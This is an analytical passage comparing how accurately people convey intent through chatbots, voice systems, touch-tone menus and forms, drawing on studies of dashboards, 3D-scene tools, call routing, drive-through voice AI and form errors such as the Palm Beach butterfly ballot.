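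A form prevents omissions only if its designer foresees them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of requirement that developers easily overlook when they write instructions for a language model. Some apply only in certain cases, such as a reminder about visas for trips abroad. Others, such as a rule against suggesting dangerous activities, rarely cause trouble when left out, but the trouble is serious when they do. The designer of a travel form could overlook these requirements for the same reasons. Some facts are also too particular for any designer to anticipate, such as the clinician's remark that a laboratory result was genetic.

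Some people leave out details because they assume the listener already knows them, and they need a different kind of field. According to Yang and colleagues, developers expect a model to fill the gaps in their prompts with common sense, as a person would. This looks reasonable given Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, in which speakers save effort by leaving out what they think they share with the listener. For example, a traveller whose employer pays only for economy class may not mention this to an agent that has booked for her before.

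An optional blank field helps her little, because she can still assume the system has her preference on record and skip it. A compulsory field gets the answer, but may make her repeat something already on record. It would be better to fill in "economy" from her earlier trips and let her change it. If she reads the field, she can see the assumption and has to act only if it is wrong.

People may also hold back information they know is relevant. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about 11% fewer than the 255.6 for the doctor, and were less suitable for judging urgency. Both groups wrote freely, so the difference came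 from who they thought would read the reports, not from the absence of a form.

The researchers suggest that people doubt whether a machine can understand what is particular about their case, and that some worry about privacy. They recommend showing patients examples of good descriptions and having the chatbot ask for missing details. That would help patients who don't know what to include, but those who don't trust the system could still leave the box empty or type "none".

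## Do people get less accurate results by chat than by form?

People who leave details out of a free-form request may still get what they wanted, so researchers have also compared the results people get by chat and by form.

Early comparisons used databases. Small and Weldon had 20 people retrieve information using English or SEQUEL. They were about equally accurate in both, but faster in SEQUEL. Researchers at New York University later ran a comparison in a real workplace, where eight people used a natural-language system and SQL. They analysed 87 tasks and 1,081 queries. SQL performed better on a range of measures, although natural language took less effort. People also did much worse than the researchers had expected from laboratory results.

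Newer experiments with language models also find that an interface can be easier to use without being more accurate.

### How accurate were the finished results?

Two experiments from the University of Pisa and Brunel University used data from a simulated factory. Some participants worked with a dashboard, a screen of charts, tables and filters where they selected the machines, dates and measures they wanted to see. Others typed questions to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Like a booking form, a dashboard has users specify what they want through fixed controls, though it doesn't submit an order.

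In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 134 industrial managers one of the two interfaces and three tasks. The first was to find the day in May when the factory consumed the most. The second was to choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a second choice. The third was to assign three specialist crews to three machines from different families, using 16 kinds of information. Accuracy scores ran from 0 to 1.

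| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the peak day | 0.93 | 0.86 | 81 | 118 |
| Choose a cutting machine | 0.87 | 0.83 | 209 | 181 |
| Assign three crews | 0.47 | 0.50 | 380 | 339 |

The chatbot did clearly better only on the easiest task, where the 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 2 to 13 percentage points. (This difference is significant in both the paper's main analysis and its robustness check, although the discussion section calls it non-significant.) Averaged over the three tasks, the chatbot scored 0.76 and the dashboard 0.73, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

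The chatbot's advantage shrank by about 11 points between the first task and the third. This may be because a dashboard suits harder questions better, since it keeps many figures in view at once. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the managers with the dashboard had also had more time to learn it by the third task.

A smaller study had different results. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly computer science students, did two tasks with each interface. People were clearly more accurate with the chatbot on one of the four tasks, choosing a cutting machine for the power-down feature. They did equally well with both interfaces at finding the peak day. Four more people out of ten correctly looked up one machine's idle time with the chatbot, but chance could explain a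 gap of that size in such small groups. There was no clear difference in how accurately people chose a sequence of machines for an urgent order.

People were more accurate with the chatbot on the peak-day task in one study and on the cutting-machine task in the other. On each of these tasks, the other study found no clear difference. The participants, the dashboard and the details of the tasks all changed between the studies, and any of these changes could explain the different results. People were not clearly more accurate with the dashboard on any task in either study.

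*Voice CMS* (Wolny and Szczerbak, 2025) compared speech with a graphical interface for giving a system something to record or carry out, which is a different task from answering a question about a factory. Seven people used both methods to add information to a digital assistant that answers hotel guests' questions. Their nine tasks ranged from reporting a broken jacuzzi to changing prices and dishes on the restaurant menu. The researchers rated each finished entry from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant it was good enough to use with guests. Entries made through the graphical interface averaged 4.54, and spoken ones averaged 4.40.

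Seven people are too few to establish that the quality is equal, and the average can be high even if a few entries are bad. The voice system also checked entries with unusual care. It asked about missing or unclear details, read out a full summary and saved the entry only after the user approved it. The result is encouraging for conversational systems that do all this, but it is weak evidence about an agent that acts on the first sentence it receives. Speech recognition can also introduce errors, and comparisons of spoken requests with telephone menus are a more direct test of this.

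### Mistakes on the way to the result

A finished result can be accurate because the system made few mistakes or because the user caught them. *A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation* (Valadez, Avina and Signer, 2026) provides some evidence about both. In the study, twelve people changed the appearance of a 3D model of a Tokyo district with about 15,000 buildings. One task was to make all the schools blue.

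In the graphical interface, participants made each change by setting a "selector", which picked out buildings by attributes such as height or use, and "layers", which specified how to draw them. In the chat version, a language model produced the selectors and layers from a typed request. Participants could see these settings in a panel but could change them only by writing another prompt. In a third version, they could use both methods. Everyone did four tasks with each version.

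Chat took an average of 134.5 seconds per task, compared with 202.2 for the graphical interface. But 33 of the 48 configurations the model generated in chat needed correction. Participants corrected 27 of them, leaving six uncorrected, or one in eight of all the chat tasks.

Most often, the model had chosen the right buildings but omitted a layer, usually the one that placed them on the map or the one that drew them in their original form. This happened less when the prompt asked for buildings in a grid or drawn as cubes, which suggests that the model tended to drop things the user hadn't mentioned. Someone who asks for blue schools presumably assumes the schools will stay on the map. The request didn't specify this, and the model left out a detail that a human assistant would supply without noticing it was missing.

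Such a mistake is fairly easy to catch because the buildings may not appear at all. If the model had instead counted universities as schools, the picture would have looked reasonable. Participants also usually found missing layers by reading the settings in the panel before applying them, and many chat systems don't offer that help. People might therefore catch fewer than 27 in 33 mistakes in an ordinary chat window, especially when the wrong value is plausible.

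People made mistakes with the graphical controls too. They forgot layers, put them in the wrong order, chose wrong attributes and mistyped values. Across the graphical and combined versions, 43% of attempts had at least one error. This isn't comparable to the 69% error rate for chat, which counts the model's faulty output rather than people's mistakes. Valadez and colleagues don't report how many tasks ended correctly in each version, which is the figure needed to compare their accuracy.

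Participants who began with the chat version noticed 54% of the model's errors, compared with 93% for those who began with the graphical or combined version. Valadez and colleagues suggest that working with the controls teaches people how the system is organised, so they can recognise when a configuration is wrong. This is plausible, but only four people began with chat, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .058). Those four also did their chat tasks in their first session, while the other eight had already done at least one session before using chat. General practice might therefore explain the gap just as well as experience with the controls.

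The participants seemed to pick up the system's terms. Early on, they wrote prompts such as "colour houses", and later they asked for objects whose "usage" equals "housing". An early request for buildings with a basement later became a request for buildings with more than one storey below ground. If the person meant the same thing both times, the second version is more precise but wrong, because it excludes buildings with a single basement floor.

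The 69% error rate reflects the model as well as the interface. The system used Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model adapted with only 150 examples. A leading model would probably omit far fewer layers, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of the remaining mistakes, and they might check less carefully if they rarely found one.

### What counted as an error

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on actions, with 73 undergraduates. The students did 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts, such as editing a profile, creating a role or deleting a post. One group used only the application's pages and forms. A second group could also use an AI assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

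Each task ended when the application received the correct type of operation, from either the page or the assistant, or when the student gave up. Suppose a student asks the assistant to update a user's details and it creates a new user instead. If she notices, asks again and gets the update, the log shows one completed task that took a little longer than usual. The study therefore doesn't measure how often either interface led to a wrong action. Dizon and colleagues also don't report how many students gave up or whether the application checked that a deletion removed the right post.

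They did look at whether students carried out risky operations themselves instead of delegating them. In the two groups with an assistant, students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, compared with 0.39 for read-only tasks, 0.35 for creation tasks and 0.25 for update tasks. The differences were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that students delegated deletions less than other operations.

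Dizon and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive, because careful and careless use can't be told apart by counting messages. A student might send two messages about a deletion because she wants to check the post first. The students were also deleting records in an application built for the experiment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more cautious with their own files. Differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than the type of task did.

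The factory studies did score final answers, but that required Figliè and colleagues to decide which answers were right. This is simple for the peak day and harder for the cutting machine. In the study of managers, they rescaled each machine's idle time (*T*) and the energy it used while idle (*E*) to run from 0 to 1, then took the average:

impact = (*T* + *E*) / 2

This choice can change which machine ranks first, as some invented figures show. Machine A idles the longest and wastes a fair amount of energy, with *T* = 1 and *E* = 0.6, so its impact is 0.8. Machine B idles for less time but wastes the most energy, with *T* = 0.4 and *E* = 1, so its impact is 0.7. The formula ranks A first, but management wanted to reduce energy costs, so a manager could sensibly choose B. In the smaller study, Figliè and colleagues had scored almost the same question by avoidable energy cost alone, which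 would rank B first.

Assigning the crews involved more of these judgements. For the maintenance crew, the scoring gave 40% of the weight to lost availability, 40% to downtime, 15% to alarms and 5% to how heavily the machine was used. The instructions listed the measures to check but gave no weights, so managers who set other priorities could lose points for a reasonable answer. This may partly explain why scores were close to 0.5 with both interfaces. Figliè and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with the scoring rule rather than absolute correctness.

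The table shows why the results of the five experiments can't be combined into a single error rate.

| Study | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valadez and colleagues, chat version | The model's configurations, before correction | 33 of 48 needed correction |
| Valadez and colleagues, graphical and combined versions | The user's own slips | 43% of attempts had at least one |
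| Dizon and colleagues | Time, clicks and messages, but not wrong actions | No error rate |
| Figliè and colleagues, 134 managers | Final answers, against a scoring rule | 0.76 by chatbot, 0.73 by dashboard |
| Figliè and colleagues, 20 participants | Final answers, against a different scoring rule | Chatbot clearly better on one task of four |
| Wolny and Szczerbak | Quality of finished entries, out of 5 | 4.40 by voice, 4.54 by graphical interface |

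The share of tasks that end with an unnoticed mistake would be the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a booking. Only the chat version of the 3D study comes close to providing it, with six in 48, and there is no matching figure for the graphical interface.

### Why speed, effort and precision come apart

Making a school blue requires the same selector and layers in a graphical interface as in chat. The user chooses them one by one in the graphical interface, whereas in chat she writes a sentence and the model chooses them. Chat saves her the same number of clicks whether the model chooses well or badly, so a drop in effort isn't evidence that she got the result she wanted.

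Assistants save clicks more reliably than they save time. In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students without an assistant averaged 10.0 clicks per task, and those told to rely on it averaged 5.7. But the two groups took almost the same time, 48.2 and 46.6 seconds. Students who could choose whether to use the assistant took 51.9 seconds, and none of these differences in time was statistically significant. With the assistant, a student has to write the request, wait for a reply and check what happened. Students in the two groups with an assistant sent it fewer than 0.4 messages per task on average, so they must have done many of the tasks by hand. The experiment therefore compares having an assistant with not having one, and its times can't show how long a task takes when the assistant does it.

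Practice also affects how much time chat saves. In the 3D study, people who used the graphical interface in their first session took 287 seconds per task, while those who used it in their third took 169. The times for chat were 129 and 120 seconds. Chat's lead thus fell from 158 seconds to 49, although each figure comes from only a few people. The managers with the chatbot were 37 seconds faster on the first task but had no clear speed advantage on the other two. In the hotel study, speaking took an average of 204 seconds, compared with 179 for the graphical interface.

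Where chat does save time, unnoticed mistakes can use it up again. Chat saved 67.7 seconds per task in the 3D study and left 12.5% of configurations with a mistake that the user had missed. Let *g* be the unknown share of tasks that the graphical interface leaves wrong. Then chat saves time overall only if putting right a missed mistake later takes less than

67.7 / (0.125 − *g*) seconds.

If tasks done in the graphical interface contain no mistakes, the limit is about nine minutes. If 5% of them are wrong, it is about 15 minutes. Recolouring a school takes far less time than that, so chat is worth using here. Sorting out a ticket for the wrong day could easily take longer, and there is also the cost of the ticket.

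The managers said all three tasks felt less demanding with the chatbot than with the dashboard. The gap was smaller on the hardest task but remained, even though the chatbot made them neither faster nor more accurate. The chatbot may have felt easier because it found and compared the figures for them, but someone who hasn't seen the figures has less to check the answer against.

The participants in the smaller factory study seemed to recognise this. When asked which interface they would choose if speed mattered, 15 picked the chatbot and three the dashboard. If they needed high confidence in the information, 18 would choose the dashboard and none the chatbot, while two said both equally. Some had repeated a question to the chatbot to see whether its answer changed. This checking takes time and effort, and a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

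People are worse at judging speed. Only four of the 12 participants in the 3D study correctly named the fastest version. Ten said the graphical interface gave them the most control, and none said chat did. But people using the graphical controls still made plenty of mistakes, so feeling in control isn't the same as being accurate.

These experiments may also make chat look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers told participants what to achieve. In the study of managers, 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted in some or all of the task's wording at least once, which a traveller describing her own trip couldn't do. The 29 finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the other chatbot users, with no clear difference in accuracy.

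The 3D study included one open-ended task, in which participants could choose how to work. Ten of the 12 combined the two methods, typically starting with a prompt and then adjusting the result with the controls. But the task had several possible solutions, and Valadez and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it. When people bring their own goals, researchers have no correct answer to compare the results with, so they would have to show participants every setting in the finished result and ask which ones they would have chosen differently.

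## What do the error records of voice systems show?

For more than twenty years, companies have used telephone systems that ask callers an open question, and fast-food chains now use voice AI to take orders. Callers have their own reasons for calling, so their calls are a useful check on experiments in which researchers gave people a goal.

Speech adds another source of error. The recogniser, which turns sound into text, may mishear a word and write "Austin" when the traveller says "Boston". It may also get every word right while the rest of the system misreads her intent, for example by treating a question about fares as an order to buy. The result may be a wrong action, such as buying a ticket she didn't want. Each of these three errors can happen without the others, so the rate of one is a poor guide to the rest.

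### Misheard words and misrouted calls

In *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing* (1999), Chu-Carroll and Carpenter describe a system they built at Bell Laboratories for a financial services call centre with 23 main departments. The system turned each caller's answer to "How may I direct your call?" into a vector (a list of numbers) based on its keywords, and compared this with a vector for each department, built from earlier calls. If only one department matched closely, the system transferred the call. If several did, it tried to generate a question to decide between them. A human operator took the calls it couldn't handle.

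Chu-Carroll and Carpenter estimated the outcome of 389 calls, first from accurate transcripts and then from the output of a recogniser with a word error rate of 23%.

| | Accurate transcripts | Recogniser output |
|---|---|---|
| Right department | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| Wrong department | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Human operator | 10.2% | 9.3% |

The speech recogniser got nearly a quarter of the words wrong, yet the number of correctly routed calls fell by only 4%. One reason is that it recognised 88% of the single keywords the router relied on, compared with 76% of all words. Someone who says "I want the balance on my car loan" will probably still reach the right department if the recogniser misses "want" and "the".

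The errors raised the number of misrouted calls from roughly 22 to roughly 39 of the 389, while the router sent slightly fewer calls to an operator. The true loss of accuracy may be larger, because Chu-Carroll and Carpenter had tested the follow-up questions only on transcripts, and they call the results for speech a rough upper bound on performance. But the transcripts suggested that human operators also misrouted 5–10% of calls or more.

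Choosing a department is also fairly easy. Callers wanted some departments much more often than others, so the choice was about as hard as picking from seven equally likely options. That takes 2.8 bits of information, compared with 6.9 for the Boston booking. A caller's sentence usually contains more clues than the router needs.

A recogniser can't use the other digits in an account number to correct one it has misheard. If it gets each digit right 97% of the time, it gets a whole ten-digit number right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Suhm, in *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces*, puts the accuracy of digit entry at 60–75% by speech and 80–90% by touch-tone, where callers press keys on the phone.

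Dictation is similar, because the product is the text. A medical note that loses the "no" from "no chest pain" is wrong even if the recogniser got every other word right. Home assistants can also mistake a word on the television for their wake word, and may then act on a request that nobody made.

### Wrong guesses from accurate transcripts

Before building the router, Chu-Carroll and Carpenter studied 4,497 calls that human operators had answered. In nearly 20% of them, the operator had to ask the caller something before transferring the call. Operators sometimes asked because they hadn't heard or understood the request, but much more often because it could have gone to more than one department. About three-quarters of the ambiguous requests left out a detail about a thing, such as whether a car loan was new or existing. Most of the others left out part of an action, such as which accounts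 to transfer money between.

A caller has little reason to know that a bank handles new and existing car loans in separate departments. Her request is clear English, and she may think it is complete. Only someone who knows how the call centre is organised can tell that a detail is missing.

Chu-Carroll and Carpenter then tested the router on 157 calls in which the first request had been ambiguous and a human operator had asked about it. The router worked from transcripts, so none of its errors came from speech recognition. It sent 52 of the calls to a department without asking a question, 12 of them to the wrong one. In the other 105 it tried to ask a question, which led to the right department in 60 calls and could not have done so in three. The remaining 42 went to an operator.

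The router was wrong in 23% of the calls where it guessed and in 5% of those it settled by asking a question. It guessed only when one department looked much more likely than the others, so these should have been the easier calls. The comparison slightly favors asking questions, because the router passed its hardest cases to an operator. The answers also came from the original conversations, and real callers might have answered the router's own questions less helpfully.

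Chu-Carroll and Carpenter considered the guessing effective and noted that human operators also guess. Under Horvitz's rule, whether a system should guess depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A misrouted caller loses a few minutes, but a flight-booking system that guessed with the same accuracy would sell many tickets that customers didn't want.

Callers can also describe their problem accurately without giving its cause. In *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* (Speech Technology), Suhm gives the example of customers who report that their internet connection doesn't work. The cause might be a faulty installation, an incomplete activation or an overdue bill, and the customers can't tell which. If a form asked them to choose one of these, they would have to guess.

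An outside observer can't always tell why a voice system made an error. In Speech Technology's *The Designer as Customer*, a caller asks her wireless provider to "add a tablet to my plan", and the system offers to take a payment. She tries every trick she knows to back out, then presses zero for a person. She writes that the system "heard" the wrong thing, but her request sounds so unlike a request to make a payment that the system may well have recognised her words and put them in the wrong category.

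### Open questions and touch-tone menus

The largest comparison of the two approaches, *A Comparative Study of Speech in the Call Center* (Suhm, Bers and colleagues, 2002), took place in a working call centre. It compared callers who used the existing touch-tone menu with a random subset whom the system asked to say briefly why they were calling. The table's figures come from an account of the study by Human Factors International, a usability firm.

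| | Touch-tone menu | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 95,904 | 3,759 |
| Chose an option or gave a reason | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Average time to route a call | 35.9 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| First choice or category correct | 70–75%, typical of good menus | 78% |

Callers were more willing to answer the open question than to use the menu. Almost a quarter of those who reached the menu immediately pressed zero to escape it. Callers who were asked the open question also got through in less than half the time, although the system asked them to try again more often.

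The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Human Factors International gives 70–75% as the usual range for a well-designed menu, not as a measurement from these 95,904 calls. A lead of three to eight points over a typical figure could disappear if this menu was better than most. Suhm also worked for BBN Technologies, which sold call-routing systems of this kind.

The 78% leaves out some of the failures as well. In his paper on design techniques, Suhm reports the same accuracy for an open question in a field trial, along with two other figures. Only 91% of callers said anything, and the system rejected 14% of the responses as too unreliable to use. If the 78% covers only the responses it accepted, the share of all callers whom it understood at the first attempt was

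0.91 × 0.86 × 0.78 ≈ 0.61.

The same adjustment lowers the menu's figure. If 75.1% of callers choose an option and 70–75% of those choices are correct, then 53–56% of all callers choose correctly. The open question still does better, but the margin depends on an assumed figure.

A smaller study had the opposite result for efficiency. Lai and Lee (2002), in *Choosing speech or touchtone modality for navigation*, asked 16 people to navigate a telephone system for retrieving messages. They succeeded more often and were faster with touch-tone, but most preferred speech, which they found more satisfying, entertaining and natural. Similarly, the factory managers who used a chatbot found their tasks less demanding but were not clearly more accurate.

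The difference in tasks may explain why the two studies disagree. An open question saves someone phoning a company from having to translate her problem into the company's categories. Someone going through her messages already knows roughly what she can do with them, and pressing a key is quick and hard for the system to misinterpret. But Lai and Lee's sample was small, and the two studies used different systems, so this is only a plausible explanation.

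Williams and Witt, in *A Comparison of Dialog Strategies for Call Routing* (2004), found more direct evidence that what the call is about matters. They tested several styles of spoken prompt in two domains, with real callers and with participants in usability tests. When the prompt offered a menu, a high share of callers in both domains gave a first answer that the system could route. With an open prompt, that share varied significantly between domains. In a domain where people didn't know how the task was organised, they succeeded most often when the system directed them step by step. They also liked this approach best, though it didn't produce the shortest conversations.

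This supports part of Shneiderman's argument that a limited set of choices helps people who don't know what they can ask for. Williams and Witt also found that callers rarely gave more than one piece of information at a time, whatever the prompt. The Boston traveller put a destination, a day and a rough time into one sentence, more than most of these callers offered. Callers may therefore answer an open question with only the first field of a form, leaving the system to ask about the others or fill them in.

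A menu can also help after an open question fails. Williams and Witt found that a structured follow-up prompt helped most when the first prompt had been open. Suhm had tried a similar second prompt that listed seven examples, such as "check your balance", plus "other". Answers averaged 2.9 words instead of 7.7. Only about 20% of the callers who heard this prompt reached the right place, but callers heard it only after saying nothing or giving an answer the system couldn't interpret.

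### Choosing from a list that nobody can see

A touch-tone menu has fixed options, as a form does, but callers have to listen to them in order. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter note that a caller who wants the balance on a car loan may have to go through four or five nested menus, each with four or five options. The caller may have to listen to as many as 25 options, remembering the best one so far. A drop-down list of 25 airports is easy to use on a screen because the traveller can skip to the one she wants.

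The limit on the length of spoken lists seems to be very low. Speech Technology's *Speech Comes to the Call Center* describes a study in which Enterprise Integration Group examined more than 400 touch-tone systems and concluded that the best number of options was three. Some offered as many as 27.

Older people have particular trouble. Human Factors International also describes an experiment by Delude (2002), in which 22 students and 22 older people tried one task on each of six telephone systems. Among the students, 82% completed at least five tasks, compared with 32% of the older people. Half of the older people completed only one or two. Both groups had the same kinds of problem, but older people who couldn't keep up with the options tended to make mistakes they couldn't recover from. The only voice-driven system had the highest success rate, even though its task required more choices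 than most of the others. But with only one voice system, the experiment can't separate the effect of speech from that of a well-designed task.

These results show that touch-tone menus are a poor stand-in for forms on a screen. Suhm and colleagues found that an open question worked faster than a menu, but neither interface had a display. A traveller using an on-screen booking form can see the options, so she doesn't have to wait for them or remember them.

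She can also see her whole instruction before she pays. On the phone, a system can read the details back, either asking her to confirm them or repeating them as it moves on, but she has to check them against her memory of what she said. If the system doesn't read back a value it supplied itself, she can't check it.

### Orders at the drive-through

Fast-food restaurants provide the most current figures. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that more than 890 Taco Bell drive-throughs have voice AI. Intouch Insight, which sells mystery-shopping services, sends people to order food and check what they receive. It counts an order as accurate if the main item, side, drink and special requests are all correct.

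The first two rows below and the 2024 figure come from Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025). The summer results come from Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026).

| Visits | Number | Accurate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Voice AI, January 2025 | 120 | 83% |
| Mobile app, January 2025 | 120 | 90% |
| Drive-through employee, 2024 | 1,651 | 89% |
| Voice-AI locations, summer 2025 | 120 | 82.5% |
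| Main study of 13 chains, summer 2025 | 2,145 | 87% |
| Voice-AI locations, summer 2026 | 120 | 90.8% |
| Main study of 13 chains, summer 2026 | 2,145 | 89.3% |

A mobile app is essentially a form, so the second row offers a comparison with voice. Nobody misheard the app orders, yet one in ten was wrong. Some customers may have tapped the wrong item, but staff must have made or packed many of these orders incorrectly. Staff presumably make similar mistakes with voice orders, so the AI can't account for the whole 17% error rate in January 2025. That rate was seven points higher than the app's, but chance could explain the gap, with 120 visits to each. The chains were also different. In the same report, employees taking orders at a counter inside the restaurant reached 95% accuracy, well above the app.

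Results varied a lot between chains. In January 2025, accuracy with voice AI was 93% at Taco Bell, 80% at Wendy's and 78% at Bojangles. Each figure comes from only 40 visits, so three more wrong orders would have lowered it by 7.5 points.

Special requests accounted for 65% of the wrong AI orders in January 2025 and 62% that summer. A request such as "no ice" depends on one or two words, so the recogniser must catch all of them. People find such requests difficult too, and in the main study, 43% of the wrong orders in 2026 involved special requests.

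In summer 2025, orders that the AI took from start to finish were 81% accurate. When the AI began an order and an employee took over, accuracy was 95%, even though employees usually stepped in because of a special request, a question or an unavailable item. This result is encouraging for human backup, but it comes from about 25 visits.

By 2026, order accuracy at the locations with voice AI had caught up with that in the main study. The rise from 82.5% to 90.8% is equivalent to ten more correct orders out of 120 and falls just short of statistical significance. The AI took no part in 28 of the 120 orders in 2026. If the 90.8% covers all 120 visits, 11 orders were wrong. Even if the AI was involved in all 11 errors, 81 of its 92 orders (88%) were right, which would be close to the average for all chains. Nearly three in ten customers still had to repeat part of their order.

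In one 2026 error that had little to do with mishearing, a drive-through AI apparently defaulted to fries as the side in a combo meal, and a shopper who wanted chili paid for an extra side. A form would have shown "fries" in the box for the side. Shoppers in the main study found a screen showing their order on only 44.4% of visits, though 85.3% of visits had some kind of confirmation, either on a screen or read aloud.

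Companies also publish how often employees have to step in, which is a different measure. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the chain's voice AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and that the share needing help from the crew has halved since January. This probably reflects real improvement. But an order can go through without help and still be wrong, and Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's router sent fewer calls to an operator when it made more errors.

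Counts of completed orders can conflict. PYMNTS also cites *QSR Magazine*'s figure that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's in 2026. At the same three chains, Intouch Insight counted 77 completed orders, which is 84% of the orders the AI worked on and 64% of all visits. The two sources must have counted different visits or defined a completed order differently.

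According to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), McDonald's new system will take orders and weigh bags before they leave the window, with a US rollout starting in 2027. A scale could catch a missing burger, but it wouldn't help the customer who wanted chili, because a bag with the extra fries would match the order the system recorded.

### Which errors remain when people type

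Typing a request avoids speech recognition errors, but not the errors that Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's router made on accurate transcripts. If a bank has two loan departments, a typed request about "car loans" is as ambiguous as a spoken one.

Rojas-Galeano (2025), in *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones*, tested this kind of routing with text instead of speech. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, had to match requests to 23 destinations in an invented telecoms company's phone menu. Another model wrote 230 requests, each meant to fit exactly one destination, then reworded each three times, sometimes adding filler words and grammatical errors.

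| How the model saw the menu | Original requests | With rewordings added |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of destinations | 89.1% correct | 86.5% correct |
| Full text of the nested menus | 81.3% correct | 77.1% correct |

The short list worked better, so even software that can read a whole menu at once benefits from a simpler one. With the rewordings included, the model correctly identified only 12–20% of the requests meant for mobile device support, depending on how the menu was presented. Rojas-Galeano suggests that overlapping options may be partly to blame. If so, a person pressing keys could have chosen the wrong option too.

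These percentages are a poor estimate of how well a current chat system would do. The leading models are far more capable than this one, and Rojas-Galeano told it to reply with only a destination, so it couldn't ask a question. Real customers' requests would also be more ambiguous than the test requests, which came from a model instructed to write requests with one right answer.

The findings about listening are less likely to apply to typed chat, which can keep a list of options on the screen for the customer to read at her own pace. The problem with the fries could happen in any medium, because a chat system can also fill in a side dish and take the payment without telling the customer.

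## When do forms and menus record intent wrongly?

A completed form leaves no field open, but its answers can still be wrong, so it isn't a reliable standard for judging how well a sentence conveys what someone wants. The traveller who bought a Thursday ticket had completed her form but overlooked a default. People also choose the item next to the one they wanted, or pick a category that only roughly fits. Sometimes the form has no box for what they care about.

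### Voting for the name in the next column

In the 2000 US presidential election, Palm Beach County in Florida used a "butterfly" ballot, which had candidates' names in two columns and a single line of punch holes between them. George W. Bush and Al Gore were first and second in the left-hand column, and Pat Buchanan, of the small Reform Party, was first in the right-hand column. The holes belonged alternately to the left and right columns, so the first was for Bush, the second for Buchanan and the third for Gore. A Gore supporter who saw Gore's name second in the left-hand column might punch the second hole and vote for Buchanan by mistake.

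Buchanan received 3,407 votes in the county's first count, about 2,800 more than analysts typically expected from voting elsewhere in Florida. Bush won the state by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. Two days after the election, Buchanan's sister and campaign manager said of the votes, "We do not believe they are all ours" (Los Angeles Times, *Bay Buchanan Sees Something Peculiar in Palm Beach Voting*).

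Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001), in *The Butterfly Did It*, estimated how many of them were mistakes. The county's absentee voters had used a different ballot, without the two columns. Among absentee voters who chose the Democrat, Bill Nelson, for the Senate, 1.7 in 1,000 voted for Buchanan. Among Nelson voters who used the butterfly ballot, 10.2 in 1,000 did. If the absentee rate reflects what Nelson voters really wanted, the other 8.5 in 1,000 were mistakes. Nelson received 269,835 votes on election day, and 89.6% of his absentee voters chose Gore, so

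269,835 × 0.0085 ≈ 2,294 mistaken votes for Buchanan

2,294 × 0.896 ≈ 2,055 of them from people who wanted Gore.

That is nearly four times Bush's margin. Absentee voters may differ from people who vote in person, but Buchanan's share did not differ significantly between the two groups in any other Florida county. People who chose the Reform Party's Senate candidate were Buchanan's natural supporters, yet he did no better among them on the butterfly ballot than on the absentee ballot. For his popularity to explain the result, he would have had to appeal to Democrats who voted in person but not to those who voted absentee.

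Fewer than one Nelson voter in 100 made the mistake. If the county had first tried the ballot on 20 of them, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.9915²⁰). The election supervisor had reportedly split the names over two pages to print them in larger type. Wand and colleagues point out that inspecting the ballots afterwards can show only which hole each voter punched, not which one they intended.

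Doctors can select the wrong patient when they order drugs on a screen. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital where doctors chose patients, medicines and doses this way. The software listed patients alphabetically in small type, so similar names appeared close together, and some screens didn't show the patient's name. Of the 261 junior doctors who completed a survey, 55% said they had found it hard to tell which patient they were ordering for at least once in the previous three months, and 23% said this happened at least a few times a week.

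### Values that nobody chose

In August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $1 billion of its own money, the loan's entire principal, as Herrick's *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank* recounts.

According to Jesse Furman, the judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, staff had to enter the interest payment as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account. That meant changing three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". They changed only the first, so the software sent the principal to the lenders by default. Two people approved the payment without catching the error because they, like the person who entered it, believed that changing one field was enough.

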